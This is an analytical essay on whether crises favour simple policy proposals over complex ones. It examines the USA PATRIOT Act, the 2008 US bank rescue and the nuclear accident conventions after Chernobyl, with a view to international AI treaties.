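# Complex policy packages that passed in crises, and what they imply for AI treaties

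## The claim that simple proposals win in a crisis, and how to test it

A policy window is the limited period after a shock, such as a war, bank failure or reactor accident, when a government can adopt a change that opposition or inertia had blocked. People who work on legislation often believe these windows favour short, easily understood proposals over complicated ones. This belief, called the simplicity advantage here, matters for AI because detailed drafts of international AI treaties appeared in 2025 and 2026. If the belief is right, a crisis that made governments willing to act would also lead them to choose something shorter than those drafts.

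The historical record is mixed. Governments have adopted complex packages in or after crises. A complex package is a law or treaty with many provisions that depend on each other or on other law, so that few who vote on it can understand all of it. Possible examples of ones that passed include the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue, the nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 and the Bretton Woods agreements of 1944. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy and the International Trade Organization were also detailed, but both failed.

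### The claim and its mechanism

In its strongest form the claim is comparative. Take two proposals that answer the same shock, would work about equally well and have equally powerful friends. The shorter and plainer one is likelier to pass, and its lead grows as the time available shrinks. (The cruder claim, that complicated laws never pass in a crisis, would fall to a single counterexample.)

The mechanism starts with short deadlines, which shift decisions towards fewer people. *Policy theories in the crisis?* says that politicians must take far-reaching decisions within 24 hours or less, though Wenzelburger and Wolf admit this may be slightly exaggerated, and that parliaments get about a week. Norbert Lammert, president of the German Bundestag during the euro crisis, told an interviewer that many members felt overburdened. A committee that would normally go through a bill clause by clause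 cannot do so in a weekend, so the judgement of a few ministers, officials and party leaders counts for more.

Those few people have other problems to deal with. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) points out that governments always face more problems than they have attention and resources for. A proposal that takes an hour to grasp therefore has an edge over one that takes a week. The decision-makers must then explain themselves in public. *Ideas and crisis in policy and administration* (Hannah, Baekkeskov and Tubakovic, 2022) reviews research on how crises change policy and stresses that somebody has to supply a convincing diagnosis and a story about what went wrong. A one-sentence remedy is easy to fit into such a story.

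Each step is plausible, but haste can also help a complex proposal. Legislators who have no time to read a text can't find fault with it either, and they may vote as people they trust advise. Wenzelburger and Wolf expect crises to increase the influence of policy experts and interest groups, who are likely to bring a detailed text. The support for this is thin, because they tested their expectations only on Spain's 2011 pension reform, where most held, especially those about international actors.

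Simple proposals might instead do worse, because exceptions and side provisions are often what a reluctant party received in return for its consent. The Loop's *Complex laws are the price of inclusive democracy* reports research finding that the European Commission's legislative proposals grow more complex when its members want different things. A proposal may be simple only because nobody has bargained over it yet.

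### What Friedman and Kingdon wrote

Most talk of policy windows draws on two authors, and neither said a proposal must be simple to succeed. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people with unpopular ideas should develop alternatives and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable. In this account, an idea has to be available when the crisis comes, and its length is not a factor.

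*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay written for people who want to influence AI policy in Washington, endorses the passage at "about 90% strength", doubting only the claim that change requires a crisis. It advises readers to wait for a good-enough crisis, say "Called it," and then "point to a binder of policy proposals", which suggests something more detailed than a slogan. The essay also quotes Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008: "Plan beats no plan." Geithner was comparing having a plan with having none, so the quote doesn't show whether a short plan beats a long one.

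The political scientist John Kingdon gave the fuller theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Problems, policy proposals and politics develop as three largely separate streams. Change comes when a window opens and a policy entrepreneur, someone who works to get a proposal adopted, joins the three. As Wenzelburger and Wolf summarise it, such a person does better with some claim to a hearing, known political connections and persistence. Because these are qualities of the advocate, someone promoting a 200-page bill can have all of them.

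Both accounts are compatible with simple proposals having an advantage. But if they imply an advantage for anyone, it is for people who did the work early, and a long text needs more early work than a short one.

### The statistical evidence

The best quantitative evidence comes from studies of how laws spread among the American states. Todd Makse and Craig Volden, in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, tracked 27 criminal justice policies across the states between 1973 and 2002. Experts rated each policy on five attributes: its complexity, its compatibility with existing practice, how easily others could observe its effects, its advantage over the previous policy, and whether a state could try it on a limited basis. Shipan and Volden (2012), in *Policy Diffusion*, describe new standards for prosecuting organised crime as complex and lowering the drink-driving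 limit from 0.10 to 0.08 percent blood alcohol as straightforward.

All five attributes mattered. Complex policies spread more slowly, and compatible ones spread more quickly. For the most complex policies, the effects of states learning from each other were half as large, perhaps because one state's experience with an intricate law does not translate well to another. Boushey (2012) studied 81 policies in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations* and also found that those with broad appeal and low complexity spread faster than complex and costly regulation.

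Crises bring public attention, so it matters more how complexity affects policies when attention is high. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (Menon and Mallinson 2022) is a replication study that uses a database pooling several older collections of state policies. It found that salience (the attention an issue receives) speeds up complex policies less than simple ones. Of all the statistical results, this one gives the most support to the claim that simple proposals have an advantage. But the effect varied substantially among the collections in the database. The basic result held under one reweighting of the sample, though Menon and Mallinson grant that this does not fully resolve the concern that researchers had gathered whichever policies were convenient. Mallinson and Jansa also showed, with 83 policies, that results in this field depend on when the researcher stops counting.

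Suppose the findings are right. They are still weak evidence about crises, because they measure how fast up to fifty governments take up a law over years or decades. In a crisis one government, or one conference, picks among the proposals in front of it within days or months. Boushey's model makes the difference precise. It divides the pace of adoption between a common outside shock and the example of other states:

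dN/dt = (a + bN)(M − N)

Here N is the number of states that have adopted the policy by time t, M is the number that could adopt it, a is the strength of the outside influence and b is the strength of contagion between states. When b dominates, N follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. When a dominates, many states act almost at once. If complexity slows a law mainly by making other states' experience less useful, it does so by lowering b. In a crisis, a dominates, and states don't wait for their neighbours' results.

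In 2020, US states adopted stay-at-home orders much faster than mask mandates. Shipan and Volden, in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, count 38 states with stay-at-home orders by April 2, up from one state little more than two weeks earlier. Governors had no time to learn whether the orders worked. A few states had mask mandates in April, but a majority had them only by August, after evidence had accumulated.

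The stay-at-home order is surely the more complicated of the two measures. Somebody has to decide which workers are essential and whether the order covers the whole state, and the economic damage is hard to foresee. A mask mandate comes close to a one-line rule. Yet stay-at-home orders spread faster. Most experts supported them, and all fifty governors had just declared emergencies that enlarged their powers, whereas national leaders contradicted each other on masks and voters split by party. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* finds that COVID policies in general spread along party lines. The two measures also differed in timing and in the state of the evidence, so comparing them doesn't refute the claim that simple proposals win in a crisis, but it does suggest that agreement among leaders and existing powers can outweigh a difference in simplicity.

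### What counts as complex

Makse and Volden could ask experts to rate their 27 policies, but no such ratings exist for a treaty of 1944, so a definition that anyone can apply is more useful there. *What makes policy complex?* (Senninger, 2023) proposes that a policy is complex if its text is difficult (long, with long or rare words and complicated sentences) and if it has many ties to other rules, which a reader must also consult to understand it.

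To check that both parts matter to readers, Senninger showed 597 people, chosen to match the British population, pairs of short passages from the opening recitals of European Union laws, which state the reasons for each law. Participants picked the passage they found easier to understand. Excluding those who failed attention checks left 536 people and 6,962 comparisons. A widely used readability score predicted 67.6 percent of the choices correctly. The number of words and the average sentence length together predicted 75.2 percent, and adding the number of references to other rules and documents raised this to 77.2 percent. The highest achievable accuracy was about 78 percent, because readers disagreed among themselves.

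Ties to other rules thus added only two percentage points. But the test used passages of a few sentences, which have little room for references, so it cannot show whether the effect would differ for a statute that amends dozens of others.

Senninger also applied the measure to more than 13,000 EU laws enacted between 1958 and 2015, to predict the share of each law's provisions that give authority to the European Commission or to national administrations. The two-part measure predicted that share better than readability did, though the reduction in error was small. Because complexity and delegation are connected, page counts can mislead. A legislature can keep a text short by leaving the hard parts to an agency, which then writes a long series of rules.

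Both parts of the definition also leave out the difficulty of the question that voters must answer. Senninger's participants read the passages, but many people who vote in a crisis do not read the text. They answer a question, usually yes or no, that can be much easier or harder than the text itself. A treaty of a hundred articles may come down to whether a country should join, while a two-page stay-at-home order may force a governor to weigh lives against livelihoods with almost no evidence. Hannah and colleagues also describe the "coalition magnet", an idea such as sustainability that attracts diverse groups because each can read its own aims into it. A long text presented as serving such an idea may gain the benefits that the simplicity advantage is supposed to give short ones.

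Perhaps the claim is true of the question being decided but not of the legal text. That version is too easy to defend, because almost any law looks simple in a one-line summary written after it has passed. A summary should count only if people were using it before the vote.

### How to compare the cases

If complex packages pass in crises, something must make up for their difficulty. The three main candidates are prior drafting, delegation and elite consensus. Prior drafting is work done on the text, or on usable parts of it, before the crisis, which leaves less to write under time pressure. Delegation leaves decisions to an agency or international body, so fewer have to be settled during the crisis. Elite consensus is agreement on the main design among the officials, experts and leaders whose consent the measure needs, and it allows everyone else to vote on trust. A single success will rarely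 show which of the three mattered, because they tend to occur together. Agreement makes drafting easier, and trust in an agency makes delegation easier.

Comparing cases therefore requires the same questions for each:

- How many days passed between the shock and adoption? For a treaty there are two answers, one for the signing and one for ratification, the domestic approval that binds a state to what its delegates have signed.
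- How long is the text, and how much does it depend on other rules?
- What existed on paper before the shock?
- What did the text leave open, and who was to settle it?
- Whose consent did the measure need, and which of them already agreed?
- Which simpler rival was available? Without one, a complicated law that passed has only beaten doing nothing.

Even good answers would be misleading if they came only from laws that passed. Imagine that over a century governments in crisis consider 100 complicated proposals and 100 simple ones, and adopt 5 of the complicated and 20 of the simple. Simple proposals are then four times as likely to pass. A historian who collects only complicated laws that passed will find five examples and no evidence that complexity made adoption less likely. The historian would find the same five examples if governments had adopted only 2 of the simple proposals, although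 complicated proposals would then have been more likely to pass.

The state studies have a similar problem, because both leave out proposals that no state passed. Boushey's 81 policies had all spread across the country, and Mallinson and Jansa chose policies that at least 42 states had adopted.

The comparison should include failed plans such as the Baruch Plan and the International Trade Organization. If either was drafted early and delegated as much as the successful plans, those features cannot have been enough by themselves. But crises often change little, so a detailed plan that failed might also have failed if it had been shorter. Hannah and colleagues note, for example, that the global financial crisis arguably left the dominant economic ideas in place in many countries.

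Fewer than ten cases are too few to estimate how often complex or simple proposals succeed, but they can show whether complex proposals have beaten simpler rivals under pressure, and under what conditions. The cases mostly exclude proposals so complicated that their backers gave up before a vote. Such proposals leave few records, and their absence biases the comparison in favour of complex proposals.

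## Laws passed within weeks: the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2008 bank rescue

If short deadlines favour simple proposals, the effect should be easiest to see when a legislature has only days or weeks. The United States Congress passed three laws that quickly. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it authorised military force. Six weeks after the attacks, it passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a long law on surveillance, money laundering, immigration and crime. In 2008, two weeks after the Treasury asked for money to rescue the financial system, Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which allowed the Treasury to commit up to $700 billion. The authorisation of force is very short, but the other two laws are complex packages.

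### Sixty words to authorise a war

On September 12, 2001, the White House gave congressional leaders a draft resolution authorising the president to use force against the nations, organisations or people behind the attacks, and also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". That last power had no time limit or named enemy, so a president could have used it against almost any country or group without going back to Congress. Key legislators objected, and the clause was dropped. Under the final text, the president may use force to prevent future attacks only by those who took part in September 11 or harboured those who did. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) reprints both texts.

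Both versions of the sentence are 60 words long, and the bargaining narrowed the power without making the text harder to read. Congress also added two short paragraphs on the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that restricts a president's use of armed forces without congressional approval. *Public Law 107-40* (2001) still fits on two printed pages.

Party leaders negotiated directly with the White House and skipped the committees. The Senate passed the resolution 98–0 on September 14, the House passed it 420–1 that night, and the president signed it on September 18. The Senate had already agreed to hold no more votes until the following Wednesday, so any change by the House would have delayed passage by several days. The House rejected a motion that would have led to a report from the president every 60 days.

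Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that the administration tried to insert "in the United States and" after "appropriate force" minutes before the vote, and that he refused. The official record of the debate does not mention this. If his account is right, it shows an advantage of short texts, because a party leader could see at once that five added words would have extended a war power to American soil.

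But the resolution was short partly because it left the main question open. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), point out that Congress did not settle whether the government should treat members of al-Qaeda as criminals or as enemy combatants. The text allowed either. The Bush administration chose to treat them as combatants, and the Obama administration later moved towards a narrower approach, neither time with a decision by Congress.

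### How the PATRIOT Act worked

The PATRIOT Act is hard to read mainly because much of it edits older laws. The best example in *The USA PATRIOT Act* (Doyle, 2002), a legal analysis written for Congress, involves the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs the surveillance of foreign agents inside the United States. Officials seeking a FISA order used to have to certify that collecting foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. Wiretaps in criminal cases had stricter rules, and defendants often argued that investigators had used FISA to get around them. Courts held that once a prosecution became the focus, officials had to stop listening or obtain a criminal wiretap order.

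The Justice Department asked Congress to replace "the purpose" with "a purpose", and Congress settled on "a significant purpose". A legislator who read only that section would have seen a change of a word or two. Understanding its effect also required knowing FISA, the criminal wiretap law and the court decisions that connected them. Senninger's measure, which counts such ties to other rules, captures this law's complexity better than a page count does.

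Other sections followed the same method. Section 216 extended the rules for devices that record which numbers a telephone calls to cover the addresses on emails, and let a single court's order apply nationwide. Section 209 moved voicemail from the strict rules for telephone conversations to the looser rules for stored email. Section 210 added credit card and bank account numbers to the records that investigators could subpoena from communications companies. Title II, which covers surveillance, has 25 sections and is only one of the Act's titles.

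### Where the text came from

The Justice Department circulated its proposals in mid-September, and Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005) dates the administration's request to eight days after the attacks. Doyle traces several sections to that request, including the change to FISA, a power to monitor computer intruders with the system owner's permission, and a provision letting communications companies disclose customer records in an emergency.

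The Senate had acted even sooner, attaching an amendment called the Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill on September 13 after about 30 minutes of debate (Wong 2005, *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*). Only Patrick Leahy, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, dissented, because he wanted more time to study the amendment.

Probably no one wrote all this from nothing in two days, or even in eight. Some sections addressed complaints older than the attacks. For example, a federal appeals court had put voicemail under the strict wiretap rules in 1998, and section 209 undid the effect of that ruling. A New York Law School professor who opposed the Act recalled, in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), that many observers saw it as a collection of proposals "repeatedly rejected in the past". If they were right, the department had followed Friedman's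 advice to keep ideas ready for a crisis.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, though, and doesn't cover the whole Act. Most of the money-laundering provisions in the House version came from a separate bill, H.R. 3004. The House numbers its bills in order of introduction, and Wong's list dates H.R. 2899 to September 17, so H.R. 3004 must have been introduced after the attacks. It may include older text, but the bill itself is not an example of prior drafting.

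### How it passed, and what Congress changed

The Senate passed its version on October 11. The House Judiciary Committee approved a different one that day, but the House replaced the committee's text with another bill's and passed it on October 12. In recordings of the debate from WNYC Studios, Maxine Waters complains that Attorney General John Ashcroft had destroyed a bipartisan bill, and Jerrold Nadler complains that the House was buying "a pig in a poke". According to the New York professor, most House Democrats received a copy only shortly before the vote. A final version reconciling the two bills passed the House 357–66 on October 24 and the Senate 98–1 on October 25, and the president signed it on October 26.

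The USA PATRIOT Act therefore passed even though legislators lacked time to read it, and the lack of time may well have helped. In the House, 66 members voted against the Act, while only one had voted against the authorisation of force. The Act's length and obscurity may explain some of the difference, but its subject must explain some too, because surveillance at home divided legislators more than retaliation abroad did.

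Accounts disagree about how much Congress changed Ashcroft's proposal. The Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline* called the law "only modestly changed", while Doyle writes of substantial modifications and additions. Besides the stricter wording on FISA, Congress required a detailed report to the court on the tracing of email. It also let victims of illegal surveillance claim at least $10,000 from the government and had the Justice Department's inspector general appoint an official to receive civil liberties complaints. These changes mostly left the department's new powers in place and added checks on their use.

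### What the expiry dates bought

The best-known check was section 224, under which many of the surveillance powers would lapse on December 31, 2005. The Department of Justice later listed sixteen provisions that would expire. Timothy Edgar of the American Civil Liberties Union, who was arguing for a serious review before renewal, attributed the deadline to reservations among members of both parties (Edgar 2005, *Memo to Interested Persons Outlining What Congress Should Do*). Posner and Vermeule credit a revolt by House Republicans who cared about civil liberties, and note that the original Senate version had no expiry date.

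An expiry date lets legislators who can't evaluate a complicated bill in time vote for it without committing to it permanently, so a mistake does less harm. The administration gave up little by accepting one in the USA PATRIOT Act. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2005) shows that the deadline did not apply to the email-tracing rules in section 216 or to section 213, which allowed searches without immediate notice to the target. Even the powers that were due to expire would have continued for some investigations already under way.

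Congress probably did not get its second look. Representative Boucher, who wanted new deadlines for the most disputed powers, told the House in 2005 that expiry was the most effective means of oversight (Congressional Record). The expiry dates had won votes for the Act in 2001, and they gave Congress bargaining power in 2005. Senators from both parties used the renewal to negotiate with the Justice Department over gag orders on people who received demands for records. But when Congress renewed the Act in March 2006, the administration had released almost none of the details that legislators needed to assess it, according to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*.

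### The bank rescue, from three pages to 451

In mid-September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the government saved the insurer AIG with an emergency loan. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke met congressional leaders on September 19 to ask for legislation, and a draft was circulating the next day.

Fox News' *RAW DATA* printed the draft, which had twelve short sections. Under it, the Treasury secretary could buy mortgage-related assets from American financial institutions on whatever terms the secretary chose, for two years and with no more than $700 billion outstanding at any one time. The secretary had to consider market stability and taxpayer protection, and to report to Congress within three months and then twice a year. Section 8 barred every court and agency from reviewing the secretary's decisions.

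Paulson and a few aides had been working on the plan for several weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*. This advance drafting had produced a request for power with few instructions for using it. Nobody knew what the troubled assets were worth, and the draft let the Treasury decide how to price them. Douglas Elmendorf, a former Federal Reserve economist, compared the request to asking for money to fight a war and promising to explain later how to fight it.

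Senator Charles Schumer did not want anything to slow the plan down. But Senator Dianne Feinstein said the plan would create an economic czar, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted oversight and help for homeowners. Over the next week, House leaders of both parties expanded the draft with the support of Paulson, President Bush and both presidential candidates. The table gives the length and fate of each version.

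| Date in 2008 | Version | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 20 | Treasury draft | 2½ to 3 pages | No vote |
| September 29 | Negotiated bill, offered as an amendment to H.R. 3997 | 110 pages | House rejected it, 205–228 |
| October 1 | Senate version, offered as an amendment to H.R. 1424 | 451 pages | Senate passed it, 74–25 |
| October 3 | The Senate's text | 451 pages | House passed it, 263–171, and the president signed it |

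The page counts for the longer versions come from *Senate Bailout Bill*, a post on the blog Credit Slips, and the votes come from *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (Webel and Murphy 2009).

The House defeated the 110-page bill. The Congressional Record's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) shows that Barney Frank of Massachusetts offered it in place of the text of an unrelated bill on tax relief for soldiers and volunteer firefighters. Paulson's three-page proposal never came to a vote, so Congress did not vote down a simple version before passing a complicated one.

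The House probably rejected the bill for reasons other than its complexity. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voted no, according to PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). The vote came a few weeks before an election, and their main objections were that the government was taking over part of the market or that taxpayers were paying for bankers' mistakes. Members could make either objection without reading the 110-page bill. Paul Ryan, a Republican who voted for it, said his colleagues' first choice was for the bill to pass while they voted against it, but too many of them acted on that preference for it to pass. The Dow Jones index fell 778 points that day.

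### What filled the extra pages

The Senate added 341 pages, about three-quarters of the final text, and almost none of them were about banks. *Legislative Bulletin* (2008), a briefing for conservative House members, describes the rescue portion as essentially identical to the defeated bill except for new language on deposit insurance. Most of the remaining text was a package of tax and energy measures. The Senate had already passed the energy portion of that package 93–2 on September 23, a week before the House defeated the rescue bill.

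Bush had warned Congress against adding unrelated measures, as ThinkAdvisor's *Paulson Plan Hits Turbulence* (2008) reported, but they could change votes. ProPublica's *Prospects for Big Bailout Rural School Aid Mental Illness Bill Seem Good* gave the example of Jim Ramstad, a Republican who had voted no on September 29. If he voted no again, he would be voting against his own bill on insurance coverage for mental illness. Senators Paul Wellstone and Pete Domenici had worked on that cause for more than a decade, according to the Congressional Record (2008). The package also included school aid that appealed to members from Washington state, and a tax break for makers of wooden arrows that Posner and Vermeule say was meant to win over Oregon's senators.

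The rescue gained 58 votes in the House between September 29 and October 3, but it isn't possible to say how many of them were won by the additions to the bill. By the second vote, the stock market had crashed, the Senate had passed the bill, and party leaders were telling the public that the rescue depended on the House Republicans who had voted against it. Some members may have changed their votes only because they were afraid.

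The law could grow by hundreds of pages in two days because much of the added text was already finished, and large parts of it had already passed one chamber. This prior drafting is weak evidence about the prospects of an intricate plan, because the new pages did not depend on the rescue or on each other. Legislators had about 110 pages of new policy to understand, so judging the difficulty by all 451 pages greatly exaggerates it.

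The bill's growth from three pages to 110 is the better test, and it mostly added oversight. Congress created a five-member board to review the programme, although the Treasury secretary was a member. The comptroller general would audit the programme and report every sixty days. Courts could overturn arbitrary decisions but could not issue injunctions against the main ones. The Treasury would receive $250 billion at once, another $100 billion when the president certified a need, and the final $350 billion unless Congress objected within 15 days. As *Legislative Bulletin* notes, an objection needed the president's signature, so in practice Congress could stop the money only with enough votes to override a veto. Credit Slips concluded that the bill contained a lot of wording and very little that anyone could enforce.

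That judgement is a little harsh. Firms that sold the government more than $100 million in assets had to give it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, so taxpayers could gain if a firm recovered. Firms that sold $300 million or more lost part of their tax deduction for executive pay. Still, the hardest questions were how to select, value and price the assets, and the draft of September 28 left these to the Treasury (Insurance Journal, 2008). Congress left most of the work of preventing another crisis to the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010.

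The most important addition gave the Treasury more freedom by allowing the secretary to buy "any other financial instrument" if this would promote stability. Posner and Vermeule say Congress granted this power without a request from the administration. But Murphy and Webel (2008), in *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*, found the same clause in a revised draft of September 21, a day after the original, so it certainly did not come from a long week of negotiation. They do not identify who wrote the clause, so Posner and Vermeule could still be right.

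The Treasury soon relied on it, announcing on October 14 that it would buy $250 billion of shares in banks. On November 12, less than six weeks after the law passed, Paulson dropped the plan that Congress had debated, which was to buy troubled mortgage assets. By mid-March 2009 the main programme had spent $198 billion on bank shares, according to Webel and Murphy.

### Did Congress have a choice?

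Posner and Vermeule believe that legislators in a crisis have "no real choice" but to hand power to the executive. They build on the Weimar-era German jurist Carl Schmitt and argue that legislatures always act too late. Before a crisis, the danger is uncertain and no group of legislators gains much by preparing for it. Once the crisis begins, a legislature has too many members and procedures to manage events that change daily.

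At that point Congress also can't rely on its usual tactic of doing nothing, because the public demands action. Legislators disagree about the alternatives or can't define them, so the executive's proposal stands out because they already have it in front of them. Party leaders fear the blame if they block it, so Congress delegates authority to the executive.

The same article contains considerable evidence that Congress bargained. Posner and Vermeule describe the executive asking to take three steps forward and Congress letting it take two. They explain that time pressure favours the more patient side in a negotiation. A president, who will bear most of the blame for a disaster, may be less patient than several hundred legislators who can share it. This helps explain why Congress could narrow the authorisation of force in two days, attach expiry dates to the PATRIOT Act and add oversight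 to the bank rescue.

In all three cases, Congress pushed back substantially on the executive's first drafts, but the executive still gained broad new powers compared with the law before the crisis. These concessions therefore look larger when compared with the drafts than with the earlier law, which is why the library association and Doyle can both be right about the PATRIOT Act.

Posner and Vermeule's evidence supports the claim that Congress tends to delegate in a crisis, but saying that it has "no real choice" goes too far. They accept that an outright rejection of the bank rescue would have refuted their view, and the House did reject it, though it reversed itself four days later. Later in 2008 the White House asked for specific authority to rescue the car manufacturers, and Congress did not grant it. The Treasury then paid for that rescue out of the bank fund, arguing that a car company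 with a lending business was a "financial institution". Congress could therefore refuse a request during a crisis, but it had already delegated so much power that its refusal had little effect.

Their argument also suggests another explanation for the success of short proposals. If the executive's draft has an advantage because it comes first, and drafts written in a hurry tend to be short, then short proposals will often succeed even if being short doesn't help them. The core of Paulson's plan survived every rewrite, which fits either explanation.

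### Why a short text worked in 2001 and not in 2008

The authorisation of force was the shortest of the three laws and passed the fastest, but this is only weak support for the simplicity advantage. Congress was not choosing between it and the PATRIOT Act; it wanted both and finished the easier one first. The bank rescue is a closer comparison because the three-page draft and the 110-page bill addressed the same problem. The long version replaced the short one in about a week, with the backing of the people who had proposed the short one. Congress never voted on the original draft, but the leaders who rewrote it evidently did not think they could pass it.

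The executive's short drafts in 2001 and 2008 were both too open-ended for Congress. The leaders could fix the 2001 draft by cutting a clause and tightening the rest of the sentence, but cutting a clause would not have made the 2008 draft acceptable. Deleting section 8 would have restored review by the courts, but Congress also wanted rules on who would supervise the spending and what the banks would give in return, which still had to be written.

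Posner and Vermeule attribute much of the difference between the two episodes to the Bush administration's loss of popularity and credibility, and to a bank rescue having more obvious winners and losers than a response to terrorism. On the day of the final vote, *Legislative Bulletin* also raised with House members the problem that control of the $700 billion would soon pass to a new Treasury secretary. With the election weeks away, nobody voting knew who that would be, whereas the authorisation of force had gone to a president in his first year.

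## The nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl

Unlike the American laws of 2001 and 2008, which needed the consent of one legislature, a treaty needs the consent of many governments and usually takes years. But governments adopted two treaties 153 days after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986. One obliges states to warn others of a nuclear accident, and the other sets terms for helping after one. States negotiated both at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons.

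Both treaties are fairly short, which lends some support to the idea that simpler agreements pass more easily in a crisis. But officials had also written much of the text before the accident, and the treaties required little of the states that joined them.

### From the accident to the treaties

Soviet authorities announced the accident only on April 28, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. In early May, the leaders of seven industrial democracies met in Tokyo and called for a convention on reporting accidents and a framework for mutual help, as Japan's delegate recalled in the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987). Australia was already pressing for the same two agreements, and on May 14 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system for the safe development of nuclear power.

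On May 21, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for a meeting of government experts to draft the agreements. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on July 21 and approved both texts by consensus on August 15, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). China's delegate later said that drafting international conventions in four weeks was unprecedented. The agency's General Conference, which includes all its members, adopted both treaties by acclamation on September 26 and opened them for signature the same day.

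The treaty on warnings, called the Early Notification Convention for short, took effect on October 27, 1986. The treaty on help, the Assistance Convention, followed in February 1987. About 60 states had signed the treaties by the time the agency's head reported to the United Nations in autumn 1986. Ratification was slower than these dates suggest, because each treaty needed only three states' consent to take effect, and a state could consent by signing, without a separate ratification. Argentina's expert found the low threshold worrying.

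### What the treaties require

The Early Notification Convention takes up seven pages in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Seven of its 17 articles deal only with disputes, signature, amendment and similar formalities. It covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, and in the transport and use of radioactive materials. If radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and be "of radiological safety significance" for another state, the government responsible must immediately notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected. It must also pass on what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures, and keep a contact point available at all times.

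Much depends on the phrase about safety significance, which the treaty does not define. Experts from Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained about this. The Dutch expert pointed out that the country where the accident happened would, at least at first, judge whether it mattered to other countries.

The Assistance Convention is longer, with 19 articles on ten pages in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Most of it covers the terms of help, such as who directs a foreign team, who pays for it and who is liable for any damage it causes. The central duty is only that a state receiving a request must promptly decide whether it can help and reply, and it may refuse. States must also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could offer, within the limits of their capabilities. They may opt out of the main rules on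 immunity and damage claims, and of binding settlement of disputes.

Neither treaty sets standards for building or running a reactor, and neither provides for inspection. The Baruch Plan of 1946, by contrast, would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. Governments knew about the gap. Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, called for universally accepted safety standards and IAEA inspections (IAEA, *Record of the First Plenary Meeting*, 1987). Belgium's delegate also said common safety criteria were needed. The conference instead reaffirmed that each country "is itself responsible" for the safety of its nuclear facilities (IAEA, *Draft of a Final Document*, 1986), and it sent Austria's proposal to the Board for further study.

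### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

Before Chernobyl, the IAEA had been working on emergency help for more than twenty years. It made an agreement with the Nordic countries in 1963 and sent its members model agreements in 1967, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). The US General Accounting Office's *International Nuclear Safety* (1985) reports that in 1982, 44 of 56 countries told the IAEA they might need outside help after a major radiation accident. Expert groups then wrote two sets of voluntary guidelines, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The second set covered warning neighbours and planning with them.

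When the Board asked for the two treaties, it told the drafters to take both sets of guidelines into account. The agency's staff prepared working drafts, which Australia's expert called invaluable. The table compares some of the guidelines with the treaties.

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Treaties of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | A release that might cross or has crossed a border and could be of radiological safety significance | Nearly the same wording, for a list of facilities and activities |
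| A practical trigger | Notify the neighbour when a plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities and its planning zone crosses the border | None |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Information in an emergency | Seven items | Eight items and later updates, which cover all seven and add the cause |
| Joint planning | Neighbours coordinate their emergency plans and test them in exercises | No duty |
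| Control of foreign helpers | The requesting state has overall control, and the helpers' own leader directs the team | The same |
| Cost of help | The requesting state pays unless both sides agree otherwise | The helper may charge or offer help for free |
| Damage caused by helpers | The requesting state handles claims and protects the helper | Similar, but states may opt out |
| Disputes that talks don't settle | Arbitration | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out |

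The biggest change was that "should" became "shall". Sweden's expert said the notification treaty created binding duties of a kind no earlier multilateral agreement had contained. But the drafters mostly made the less burdensome parts binding. They dropped the practical trigger and the joint exercises, and they let states opt out of several rules that could be expensive or awkward.

Argentina's expert objected that the treaty did not reflect all of the 1985 guidelines, specifically the chapters on reportable events and joint planning. Iran's expert had tried to restore some of the planning by adding a few words on "advance emergency response planning" to the article on agreements between neighbours. By the Iranian account, the American expert opposed even a weakened version. The United States considered the treaty adequate without additional arrangements.

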